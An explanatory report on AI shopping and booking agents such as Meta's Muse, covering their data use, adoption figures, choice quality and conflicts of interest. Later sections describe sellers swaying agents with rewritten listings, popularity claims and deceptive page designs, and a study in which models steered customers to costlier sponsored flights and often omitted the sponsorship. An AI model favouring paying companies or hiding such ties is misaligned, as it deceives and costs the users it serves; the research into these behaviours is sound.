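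Data from Muse would clearly be useful for training Meta's models, though Meta hasn't said that it built Muse to collect it. While a chatbot's records show questions and answers, an agent's records can show what was on a page, what the agent clicked and whether the order went through. They also cover checkouts and account pages, which a developer can't simply collect from the open web because they are behind other companies' logins. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview by Stripe's co-founder John Collison, Zuckerberg said that Meta trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents". Examples of real errands that went wrong would be valuable for that training.

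The same information helps the agent serve the person it came from. In one of Meta's examples, Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations. This is convenient for the host, but the friends may never have agreed to share that information with Meta's agent. Security researchers found that Muse extracted information on users' personal contacts, according to *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026), which draws on reporting by *Wired*. The finding shows that an agent can collect information about people other than its user, but it doesn't establish what Meta used the information for. Concerns about data persisted when Muse reached Britain in November, as Hutchinson noted in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (2026).

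### Keeping users, and reaching them directly

An agent that has learned a household's habits is harder to replace than a chatbot. Anyone who switches from Muse to a Dot has to reconnect accounts, set permissions again and explain the household's preferences again, such as which foods the children won't eat. The Autorité de la concurrence warns that stored histories make switching costly and difficult. This makes it worthwhile for a provider to lose money on new users at first, because those who stay can bring in fees and subscriptions for years.

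Zuckerberg told investors that the longer early users had used Muse, the more likely they were to keep using it. This fits the idea that an agent's memory makes it harder for users to leave. But the same pattern would appear if people who disliked Muse left in the first week, so it doesn't show that anyone feels locked in. No developer presents lock-in as a goal. They describe memory as a feature, though it can both help users and discourage them from switching.

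Companies also want to be the first service people turn to. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, interprets Dots as a bet that OpenAI can use its huge consumer audience to succeed with agents. OpenAI has good reason to try, because ChatGPT users who start giving their errands to Muse may take their questions there too.

Depending on another company for access to its users has been expensive for Meta. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, which Meta estimated would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Muse still needs Apple's app store to reach many iPhone users, but it works in a browser on Meta's computers, and people can also use it on the web or through WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Meta has also been adding it to its smart glasses. Perplexity built its own browser, Comet, so that it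 wouldn't have to rely on Google's Chrome.

The independence is only partial, because an agent still needs access to the shops and mailboxes where its users have accounts. But the provider receives the request first. If a user asks Muse for a kettle, Meta's agent decides whether to look on Amazon, eBay or a small shop's own site. A user who opened the Amazon app would already have made that choice. Osmonbekov observes that this gives Meta more influence over which sellers people discover, which could become valuable even if the fees never amount to much.

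### Why some merchants welcome agents and others don't

An agent can bring a little-known shop customers it would never have found. In the *Muse Wonder* interview, Wang described having Muse buy obscure teas every week from farms in places such as Taiwan and Japan. Wang runs Meta's AI work and is hardly a typical customer, but the example shows what a small seller could gain. An agent can read through more pages of unfamiliar suppliers than most people would, so a farm doesn't need a famous brand or an advertising budget to reach buyers.

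A transaction fee can also be a better deal for a merchant than an advert, because the merchant pays only when it makes a sale. Whether the merchant gains depends on how many of those sales are new. Suppose a shop makes $8 on an $80 order before paying the agent provider $1.60. It keeps $6.40 if the sale is new, but is $1.60 worse off if the customer would have bought from it anyway. The shop gains overall if more than one in five of its agent orders is new. A shop that makes only $2 on the order would need more than four in five to be new, so the fee is riskier for grocers and other businesses with thin margins.

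Merchants also lose information about their customers. On its own website, a shop can see which products people compare, where they hesitate and what they leave in the basket. When an agent does the shopping, the shop may see little more than the order. The Autorité de la concurrence warns that losing this data could make shops' own service worse. The loss also makes it harder to suggest related products or invite the customer back, and a shop that can't do this depends on the agent to choose it again.

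Large platforms have advertising income to protect as well. Amazon earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who paid for prominent places in its search results. Those places are worth less if customers send an agent and never look at the page. This gives Amazon a commercial reason to keep Perplexity's agent out of its shop, whatever the legal merits of its case. Sellers may feel differently, because an agent that ignores paid places could save them the cost of buying one.

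Businesses that sell something scarce have a different problem, because persistent agents bring them more requests but nothing more to sell. A popular restaurant, for example, can fill its tables without agents' help. Resy, which takes restaurant bookings, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios.

Li conceded that adoption by businesses "will likely be uneven" because some are wary of giving up their customer relationships, but expected more to join as agents proved safe. Some may join reluctantly. The Autorité de la concurrence estimates that AI agents account for less than 5% of online shops' traffic today and thinks their share could reach 20% to 25% by 2030. A shop that can fairly comfortably turn away one visitor in twenty would find it much harder to turn away one in four, even if it disliked the agent provider's terms.

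## How often do people let agents buy and book for them?

Many people now ask AI what to buy, but very few let an agent buy it for them. Landymore reports that agents placed $20 million of orders through Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, and that Stripe handled $40 billion of payments of all kinds in the same period of 2025. If the 2026 total was similar, agents accounted for about 0.05% of it.

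### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Someone replacing a kettle might ask ChatGPT which model is best, follow a link from its answer to a shop, ask the shop's AI assistant whether the kettle has a filter, or tell Muse to buy one. Reports on AI shopping count all four, but an agent makes the purchase only in the last case.

Headlines often blur the difference between using AI to help with shopping and letting it buy. Retail Times' *Gen Z got AI to do their Black Friday shopping* (2026) reports that 69% of young British shoppers used an AI assistant. The article is about hunting for bargains, but the headline and the figure together make it sound as if most of them handed over the whole job.

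Forter, which helps shops detect fraud, defines its terms more carefully in *Agentic BFCM* (2026). It counts an order as "agentic" only if an agent placed it, and treats "AI-influenced sales", in which AI played any part, as a separate and much broader measure.

The choice of measure can change the result several hundredfold. The software company Salesforce forecast that AI would drive $75.8 billion of the $357 billion that shoppers worldwide would spend online in Cyber Week, or about 21%. This forecast almost certainly covers all sales influenced by AI, including those not made by agents. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) compares it with agents' share of transactions, which was under 1%, and concludes that AI fell short of expectations, but low sales by agents don't show that the forecast was wrong.

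### Advice is common, trust is not

Asking for advice is by far the most common of the four. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, and *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a similar figure for that day. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 69% of US consumers planned to use AI for holiday shopping, most often to find deals, compare prices and summarise promotions.

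These surveys count even people who asked AI a single question, such as one about shoe sizes. The number is smaller by a stricter measure: about one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026).

Wahba reports that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, less than half the share who have used it for shopping. Far fewer than 23% have actually let an agent buy something.

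### Why fast growth can still mean few visits

Visits through AI links are growing quickly. According to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), people clicked through from AI services to US shops 91% more on Cyber Monday 2026 than a year earlier, and 1,373% more than in 2024. Wahba cites a rise of 393% in the first quarter of 2026. Yet the consultancy Bain found in November that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic.

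Both can be true because the growth started from almost nothing. A rise of 393% means nearly five times as many visits. If AI links used to bring a shop 2 of every 1,000 visits, they would now bring only about 10.

Percentages can also make steady growth look like a slowdown. Adobe's figures imply that AI visits rose by about 671% in the year to Cyber Monday 2025. Growth then fell to 91% the following year, but that year added slightly more visits than the one before. For every 100 visits in 2024, there were about 771 in 2025 and 1,473 in 2026.

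Growth in agents' purchases is also measured from a low starting level. Stripe reported that agents' spending through Link reached 115 times its level on 1 September, a week before Meta launched Muse, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). The four-day total of $20 million averages $5 million a day, and dividing that by 115 gives a starting level of only about $43,000 a day across all agents that used Link.

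Forter found that agents' orders at the shops it serves grew 16-fold over roughly the same three months, and were 197 times as numerous as in the 2025 peak season. The growth figures are therefore 16-fold, 115-fold or 197-fold, depending on the starting point and the company counting, and none of them measures how much agents buy.

### Do assistants make people spend more?

Retailers' own assistants already support far more sales than independent agents do. Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion of additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business, according to a report by the consultancy Kearney that Wahba cites. Walmart said customers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer.

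The same figure could appear even if Sparky had no effect on how much people spend. Suppose a shop takes 100 orders, 20 at $150 and 80 at $50, so the average order is $70. Customers use the assistant for 4 of the large orders, because expensive products raise more questions, and for 5 of the small ones. Those nine orders average about $94, which is 35% above the shop's average, even though the assistant didn't change any purchases.

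Some evidence suggests that AI attracts big spenders. PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that people who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend $2,044 over the holidays, 46% more than the average shopper. AI may have encouraged some of that spending, but people with long gift lists also have more reason to use AI.

The Agile Brand Guide reports that brands with their own AI shopping agents increased sales 69% faster than traditional retailers. This is weak evidence that the agents caused the difference, because a brand that can build an agent may also have a better website, a bigger advertising budget and more fashionable products.

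Adobe found that on Cyber Monday, visits through AI links ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits, compared with 17% more often a year earlier. They also brought in about twice as much revenue each. It isn't clear why. People may compare products in the chatbot and click only when they are ready to buy. But these visitors also looked at 47% more pages, which suggests that many were still choosing. Perhaps they were more eager to buy, or were buying something expensive.

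A retailer could find out whether its assistant increases spending by showing it to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves' total spending. Amazon's $12 billion is described as additional sales, so it depends on an estimate of what customers would have bought without the assistant. Even if that estimate is right, the assistant accounts for only a small part of Amazon's sales.

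### What agents bought over the Black Friday weekend

The 0.05% at the start of this section comes from comparing agents' orders in 2026 with Stripe's payments in 2025. The 2025 total seems sound, because FXC Intelligence reports that cross-border payments of $4.4 billion made up 11% of it, which also gives $40 billion. But figures from the same year would make a better comparison.

Adobe's daily figures add up to $41.5 billion of online spending at US retailers from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026. The table shows how agents' share changes depending on the comparison used.

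| Comparison | Agents' share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' orders through Stripe in 2026, against all Stripe payments in 2025 | 0.05% | Compares two different years |
| The same orders, against Adobe's total for US online retail in 2026 | 0.05% | Agents' orders include travel, while Adobe's total covers retail |
| Only the retail part of those orders, against Adobe's total | About 0.03% | The retail part, a little over half, is an estimate |
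| Manic's count of one order in 6,150 | About 0.02% | Counts a kettle and a laptop as one order each |

Agents account for a smaller share of orders than of spending because their orders are larger. Forter puts the average at $218, against $98 for purchases people make directly. Here too, the difference probably arises because people choose when to use AI, and few would set up an agent for a purchase as small as a bottle of shampoo.

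Stripe's figure also misses some purchases. In October, Konrad (2026) reported in *Data* that about 200 agents used Link, including Muse, Grok's agents and a newer one called Instinct, but that OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet use it for purchases by agents. Forter's data give a rough idea of how much is missing. In the week before Cyber Monday, Muse placed 53% of agents' orders at the shops Forter serves, Grok 19%, Instinct 6%, OpenAI's products 20% and Google's 2%. If the $20 million covers only Muse, Grok and Instinct, which placed 78% of those orders, agents' purchases would total about $26 million, still only about 0.06% of Adobe's total.

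This correction is crude, because Forter's data cover only its customers' shops and count orders rather than dollars. Link may also miss purchases an agent makes with a card the shop already has on file. But agents' sales would have to be about 20 times higher to reach even 1%.

The number of buyers is small too. Stripe put the average purchase over the first three days of the sales at $248, so $20 million is roughly 80,000 orders. Since 31% of buyers made at least two purchases, there were at most about 60,000 buyers. Osmonbekov reported that Zuckerberg said over 10 million people had used Muse. Even if all the buyers used Muse, they would be about 0.6% of the people who had tried it.

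Agents placed 80% of their orders through ordinary web pages in the week of 23 November, up from 15% in the week of 7 September, according to Forter. The rest went through commerce protocols. Orders through protocols probably still grew, because the total rose 16-fold, but Muse and Grok brought in far more orders through web pages, which don't require shops to adopt a protocol.

### Travel, email and other errands

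Flights, hotels and other travel made up more than 40% of agents' spending through Link in early to mid-November, FinWave Japan reports. Retail overtook travel on Black Friday, with 63% of spending. Over the week to 30 November, retail accounted for 51%, travel 33%, household administration 5%, events and entertainment 3%, and everything else 9%.

Travel probably makes up a smaller share of bookings than of spending, because trips are expensive. Forter's average was $509 for travel, $249 for physical goods and $119 for food delivery. Travel still suits agents well, because planning a trip involves comparing many combinations of dates, routes and hotels, which is more tedious than reordering washing powder.

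Payment data can't show how often agents do tasks that involve no payment, such as sorting email or booking a free appointment. Muse's popularity suggests that people want it for more than shopping, or at least want to try it. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reported on 22 September that Muse topped Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. But a chart position reflects downloads, and someone who downloads Muse may never connect a mailbox to it.

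### Weak demand, or a product that is too new?

The low figures could mean that people don't want agents to shop for them. Landymore reports that Brian Stempeck, co-founder of Evertune, which tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing". Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director, thinks shopping is "not really a problem to be solved", because many people enjoy it. His argument is more convincing for clothes than for kettles or insurance. The gap between Muse's millions of users and the roughly 60,000 buyers also fits weak demand, since many people had a shopping agent but didn't use it to buy anything in the busiest shopping week of the year.

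Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's chief economist, blames the product's newness. "This is a three-month-old technology", he told the *New York Times*, and its users seem to be coming back. Muse was less than 12 weeks old on Black Friday, and Stripe announced its payments through Link for US consumers only. ChatGPT Wallet was two weeks old and still limited to some US subscribers. Agents also still make bad choices fairly often, and some websites block them.

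Stripe's data on repeat purchases give Tedeschi some support. Of the people who bought something through an agent, 56% did so again, and 78% of those who had made nine purchases made a tenth. The 78% figure is less impressive than it looks because, as with Muse's early users, people who disliked agents had probably already left. The 56% figure may be too low because 41% of buyers over the weekend were new and had little time to buy again.

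Agents' spending through Link was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the previous Friday, but ordinary shoppers also spend much more on Black Friday. Agents' spending had already reached about 80 times its September level by mid-November, so most of the increase since September came before the sales.

The product's age is enough to explain agents' tiny share, since few payment methods could win even 1% of online spending in three months, but it doesn't show that the share will become large. Distrust can't be the only obstacle, because 23% of adults say they would trust AI with a transaction, and only a minute fraction of them used an agent that weekend. Spending in January and February should be more informative, because the discounts will be over and the people who tried an agent on Black Friday will have had time to decide whether to use it again.

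## How well do agents choose, and can sellers sway them?

The 22 agents in Visa's shopping test succeeded on only 57% of their trips. The best agents did much better, though none was fully reliable. Other experiments show that a product's position on the page, a label beside it or a reworded description can change what an agent buys.

### How Visa judged a shopping trip

The shopper in Visa's test was another AI agent. Visa gave it a list of needs, but it volunteered only some of them (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). On one trip, it was shopping for a television and mentioned a brand that a relative had recommended. It didn't mention its budget or that the set had to suit gaming and play family videos in a particular format.

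To pass, an agent had to uncover every need on the list and then buy the right product, or nothing if none fitted. Visa (2026) designed this rule to exclude lucky guesses, so an agent that bought the right television without asking enough questions failed. The share of trips that ended well for the shopper may therefore be somewhat higher than 57%.

The test had 15 scenarios, and every agent attempted each one three times, for 990 attempts in all. Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse tied for first with 82%, a Claude agent came third with 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. The weakest agent passed 29%.

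The agents were also inconsistent, passing all three attempts at a scenario only 34% of the time. That figure would be about 19% (0.57³) if every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, and 57% if each agent either always passed or always failed a given scenario. The real figure lies between the two, so some agents reliably passed some scenarios, but many other results depended on luck. This matters because someone buying a television, for example, usually sends an agent only once.

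About 54% of the failed attempts still ended in a purchase, which is roughly 23% of all attempts. An approval step may not prevent the purchase of a television that lacks a feature the user forgot to mention, because the user may not think to check for it.

Visa emphasises the value of asking questions. In its test, the five models that uncovered the most needs passed 70% of the time, against 44% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Some of this gap is built into the test, since models had to uncover the needs to pass. *EComAgentBench* (2026) offers more independent evidence that unstated needs are the main difficulty. Seven models averaged 51.8% accuracy on tasks with at most one implicit requirement but 27.2% on tasks with three or more, whereas adding explicit requirements had no such effect. GPT-5.4 questioned the user in every task and models such as Claude Opus did so in only 10–20%,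 but the models that asked early did no better on implicit requirements.

Visa has a stake in these results. It sells products meant to make agents' purchases trustworthy, and a survey for Visa found that the share of people who trust AI with a payment rises from 23% to 61% when Visa secures it. A worrying result could help sell that security, but a disastrous one would hurt Visa, which also wants agents to succeed and had predicted that millions of people would buy through them by the 2026 holidays. The test covers the choice of product, not the payment, so Visa's security products wouldn't have fixed the failures it found. Visa has also published replays of the attempts, which outsiders can check.

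*Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had ten models buy and sell in a simulated market. Their average scores on 200 tasks ranged from 66% to 86%, in line with results from other simulations.

### Telling a bias from a sensible preference

Neither pass rates nor ordinary sales records show why an agent chose one product over another. If agents usually buy the first kettle on the page, they may favor whatever is listed first, or the shop may list its best kettle first.

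A randomised test can separate the effect of a product's position from the effect of the product itself. Suppose researchers show an agent two identical kettles, A and B, and swap their positions at random over many trials. An agent that ignores position should pick the first kettle about half the time. If it picks the first one in 70% of trials, position must be the cause, because nothing else differs between the kettles.

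The method also works for products that aren't identical. Suppose an agent chooses kettle A in 80% of trials when A comes first and in 40% when A comes second. The average, 60%, measures the agent's preference for A when each kettle comes first equally often. The gap of 40 percentage points is the effect of position. Researchers who tested only one order would have concluded that the agent strongly preferred A if A came first, or slightly preferred B if B came first.

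*A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* found a preference that did not depend on the order of the options. Given a cheaper three-star hotel and a more expensive four-star one, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper hotel in both orders, while DeepSeek-R1 7B and Phi-4 Mini chose the more expensive one in both. Neither choice is wrong, but two users who make the same request could pay quite different amounts if their agents use different models.

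*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) swapped the names of items' sources while keeping the content fixed, and found that agents favour some sources over others.

An average over both orders can be misleading. An agent that always takes the first option chooses A exactly half the time, so it looks indifferent when it is ignoring the products. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that, across 27 sets of trials, the share of choices in which older models picked the first of two texts ranged from 11% to 92%, so some models leaned heavily towards the second text.

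### Eight products on a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed experiment on agents' shopping habits, reported in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They built a mock shop with eight products in two rows and asked an agent to buy one. For each trial they shuffled the positions, changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels at random. The labels marked a product as "Sponsored", as the shop's "Overall Pick" or as nearly out of stock. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made almost 4,000 choices.

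Because the labels were random, products marked "Overall Pick" were on average no better than the others, and any extra sales came from the label itself. To measure each effect separately, the researchers fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives every product *i* a score V, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price and so on. The probability that the agent chooses the product is:

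P(i) = e^V(i) ÷ the sum of e^V over all products on the page

Anything that adds β to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product that the agent chooses 10% of the time without the label has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The label raises the odds to 0.32, a probability of about 24%.

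The table applies the same calculation to other changes, always starting from a product that the agent chooses 10% of the time. The rows for reviews, price and low stock are this report's own calculations from the published coefficients.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
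| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Low-stock label | 9.3% (no clear effect) | 9.1% (no clear effect) | 7.3% |

All three models preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed, as a sensible shopper would, but the size of some effects is harder to justify. Raising a product's rating by a tenth of a point doubled its chances of being chosen by GPT-4.1. The shop's endorsement more than quadrupled a product's chances with Gemini, which gives whoever awards the endorsement a great deal of power.

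Position on the page also mattered a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner produced only half that gain. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that 77% of all choices came from the top half of the page. With Claude and GPT-4.1, a seller that moved from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without losing sales, but with Gemini it could raise its price by only about 17%.

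Allouah and colleagues then tried to remove the position bias, but telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Replacing the web page with a plain text list didn't remove the bias either. Claude and GPT-4.1 now favoured the first item, and Gemini the third. This matters for connectors and commerce protocols, which also have to return products in some order. Telling the agents to ignore position and put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", though some position bias remained. Users can therefore get better choices by stating what matters to them.

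The experiment shows that agents are biased, but it had no human comparison group, so it does not show whether they are more biased than the shoppers they replace. People, too, favour the top of a page and products with badges. A real agent can also look beyond a single page of eight products.

The same five researchers, including Besbes and Kanoria, later reran the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Their poster reports that, again, position affected each model differently, a "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chances of being chosen, and the shop's endorsement raised them. All three models date from November 2025, so they are newer than those in the first round but older than Muse and Dots.

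### Listings written for agents

If agents respond to small details, sellers can adjust those details. Allouah and colleagues tested this by having a second AI model rewrite one product's description. They gave the model the page and each competitor's market share, and told it not to invent features or use irrelevant keywords. The buying agent then repeated the same 200 trials with the new description.

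When a seller rewrote its product description, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a few produced large gains, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for an iPhone cover with Gemini. Only one seller in each category changed its description, so the gains could shrink if competitors did the same.

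Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the monetary value of single sentences. They took two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one, and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. In 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, six kinds of sentence each led agents to choose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. An agent would be as likely to choose a $121 pair of headphones with the strongest kind of sentence as an otherwise identical $100 pair without it.

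Some of these sentences contain information, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers", which is a reason to buy a product if it is true, although the agents had no way to check. Others only reword a fact. Describing one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" gives both the same return rate, yet the first wording was worth one of the largest price premiums, which is a clear bias.

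Unfounded claims of popularity can also lead agents to choose worse products. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced agents' accuracy on shopping tasks by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points across all the models tested.

A seller can do all of this just by writing an advert that an agent reads, without paying the agent provider or hiding commands in a page.

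### When the first offer wins

The simulated market in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) adds sellers that can reply. Microsoft used a simulation because researchers can't safely study manipulation among real customers. Customers' agents search for a restaurant or a contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

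Each customer wants up to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The benefit from a purchase is:

utility = value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of the items, and fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants outdoor seating and a meal that costs $12 on average, so the meal is worth $24 to them. If the agent buys it for $11 at a restaurant with outdoor seating, the customer gains $13. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the customer loses $11.

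When the agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. When they had to write their own searches, the leading models did worse, but still beat a strategy of buying the cheapest matching meal without checking for extras.

Longer lists of results made the choices worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it can do. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

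This is probably because every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. A fast reply gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as better quality did. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first and accept it. Taking the first acceptable offer went against the agents' instructions to find the lowest price that met every requirement, though it can be sensible when a quick decision matters more than a better deal. In a real market, such agents would encourage restaurants to spend money on faster replies instead of better food.

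### Pages designed to mislead

Some websites use deceptive designs, often called dark patterns, to push visitors into choices they didn't intend. A shop might preselect an extended warranty, or make a subscription easy to start but tedious to cancel.

*DECEPTICON* (2025) tested whether such designs also work on agents that use web pages. All the agents were highly susceptible, including one built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the most capable models. The leading agents succeeded more than 99% of the time on the same tasks without the deceptive designs, so the designs caused the failures. Agents were especially susceptible to extra steps that blocked the usual route and to claims about what other people were doing.

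Agents can also protect people from these tricks. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market whose contracts included a pre-ticked add-on that renters could cancel online before a deadline. Renters acting alone cancelled in time on 36% of rentals, compared with 97% when an agent had permission to cancel for them. The renters were also AI models, and they read the small print far more often than real people do, so the benefit for humans could be different.

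Sellers in this market could hinder agents by accepting cancellations only by telephone, which cut the success rate with an agent to 13%. The simulated agent could act only online, so one that makes calls, as Gemini does in most US states, might do better. But a business can have a person answer the calls, and this kind of obstruction works even on an agent that isn't fooled.

### One flaw in millions of copies

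Individual shoppers have quirks too, but many of these cancel out. Suppose a million people choose between two equally good kettles. If their quirks are independent, each kettle will sell about 500,000, usually within 1,000 either way. Now suppose they all use the same agent, which picks the first option 56.3% of the time, the average in Buecheler and colleagues' trials. If the shop always lists the same kettle first, it will sell about 563,000 of that kettle and 437,000 of the other, a shift of 63,000 sales caused by a bias too slight for any single user to notice.

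People's quirks aren't fully independent of one another, because people also tend to favour the top of a list. In an experiment with lists of songs, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most AI models had less position bias than people did. In two of the conditions, the researchers shuffled the songs separately for each participant so that the bias couldn't favour any one song. A shop could do the same for agents, though it would have to give up selling the top places.

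Shared flaws are also easier to exploit. A seller can test a sales pitch 200 times on a copy of a customer's agent, which it couldn't do with the customer, and keep the wording that works best. The same wording should then work fairly well on everyone who uses that agent.

Identical agents can also make sales less stable. Allouah and colleagues found that agents often concentrate their purchases on a few products and ignore the rest, and that a model update can drastically change which products they favor. In the week before Cyber Monday, Muse placed about half of agents' orders at the shops Forter serves. A seller could therefore lose much of its business from agents overnight after an update to Muse, even if its products and prices stayed the same. Competition between agents reduces this risk because their biases differ.

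### Have better models reduced the problem?

Newer models have fewer of the most basic flaws. Allouah and colleagues report that agents have improved at simple tasks where one product is clearly best. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, the position of the options changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by at most about two points in two of the tasks. GPT-5.4 chose the same hotel whichever order the options came in.

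Position bias may return when the choice is harder. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models lists of up to 160 options in tasks unrelated to shopping and found that they favoured early options more as the lists grew, with smaller models affected most. A test with two hotels is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would choose from a long list of products. Claims of popularity still misled every model in the March 2026 study that measured their effect.

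Recent studies don't always test recent models. Buecheler and colleagues published their audit in October 2026, but ran their full set of tests on GPT-4o, which is more than two years old. Visa's test includes current models, and the five most expensive passed 67% of attempts, compared with 50% for the five cheapest. An agent provider that pays to serve millions of free users has an incentive to give them a cheaper model, so the best scores may not reflect what most people get.

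Agents could also learn from experience. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated platforms competing for a place in an agent's recommendations. A third of the platforms' proposals used confident, one-sided praise, and these took 73–78% of the top places. When the agent kept a record of whether each platform's earlier claims had proved true, these proposals' share fell to 36–41%, close to the third they would get if praise made no difference. Users also more often bought the product that suited them.

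Such a record takes time to build, because users can check only the claims about products they buy. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of purchases needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. This is manageable for groceries, which people buy often, but a household that buys a television every eight years will never collect enough evidence on its own. Its agent would need to learn from other users' purchases.

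## Whose interests does an agent serve?

An agent can follow every instruction from its user and still make choices that suit companies that pay its provider. In experiments, AI models often favoured such companies, and few people noticed the influence. It is unknown whether Muse, Dots or any other agent on sale does this, because users see only the result and providers publish little about how their agents choose.

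### Two hotels and one commission

Suppose a user asks an agent for a well-reviewed hotel near Lisbon's main station for under $220. Two hotels are equally good and both cost $200. Hotel A pays the agent provider a 10% commission, and hotel B pays none. The agent books A, the provider earns $20, and the user loses nothing.

A month later, B cuts its price to $185. If the agent books A again, the provider still earns $20 and the user pays $15 more than necessary. But the agent has followed its instructions, because A is well reviewed, near the station and under $220. An approval step wouldn't show the user B's lower price.

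Even a rule that lets an agent consider commission only when options are equally good for the user can be abused, because somebody has to decide what counts as equal. Hotels differ in noise, breakfast and distance from the station, and the provider can earn commission more often by treating more of these differences as too small to matter.

In an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief executive said that taking money to rank a worse hotel above a better one would probably be "catastrophic" for users' relationship with ChatGPT. Altman thought a fee was probably acceptable if OpenAI took the same cut from every hotel. In the example, a 10% cut would bring in $20 from A and $18.50 from B, so the provider would earn only $1.50 more by choosing A. A flat fee would remove that difference. But the provider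 would still earn nothing from a hotel that refused to pay, or from telling the user to stay with a friend.

### What models do when one option pays

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 23 models in a similar position. Each model advised a customer on flights. The company's instructions encouraged but didn't require it to favour airlines that paid a commission. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as an otherwise equal one. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random, so a bias towards particular airlines can't explain the results.

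In another test, the customer asked for a specific flight that wasn't sponsored. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and in 89% of those cases it didn't mention the sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 omitted the sponsorship even more often, though it almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so a check for lies would have missed these behaviours.

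Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off, at 64% against 49% for poorer ones. Wu and colleagues model a customer's benefit from a ticket as:

benefit = (value − cost) ÷ wealth

By this formula, an extra $300 hurts someone with $3,000 a hundred times as much as someone with $300,000. A seller that charged each customer as much as they could bear would also charge poorer customers less, so a model that kept their costs down would not necessarily be considerate.

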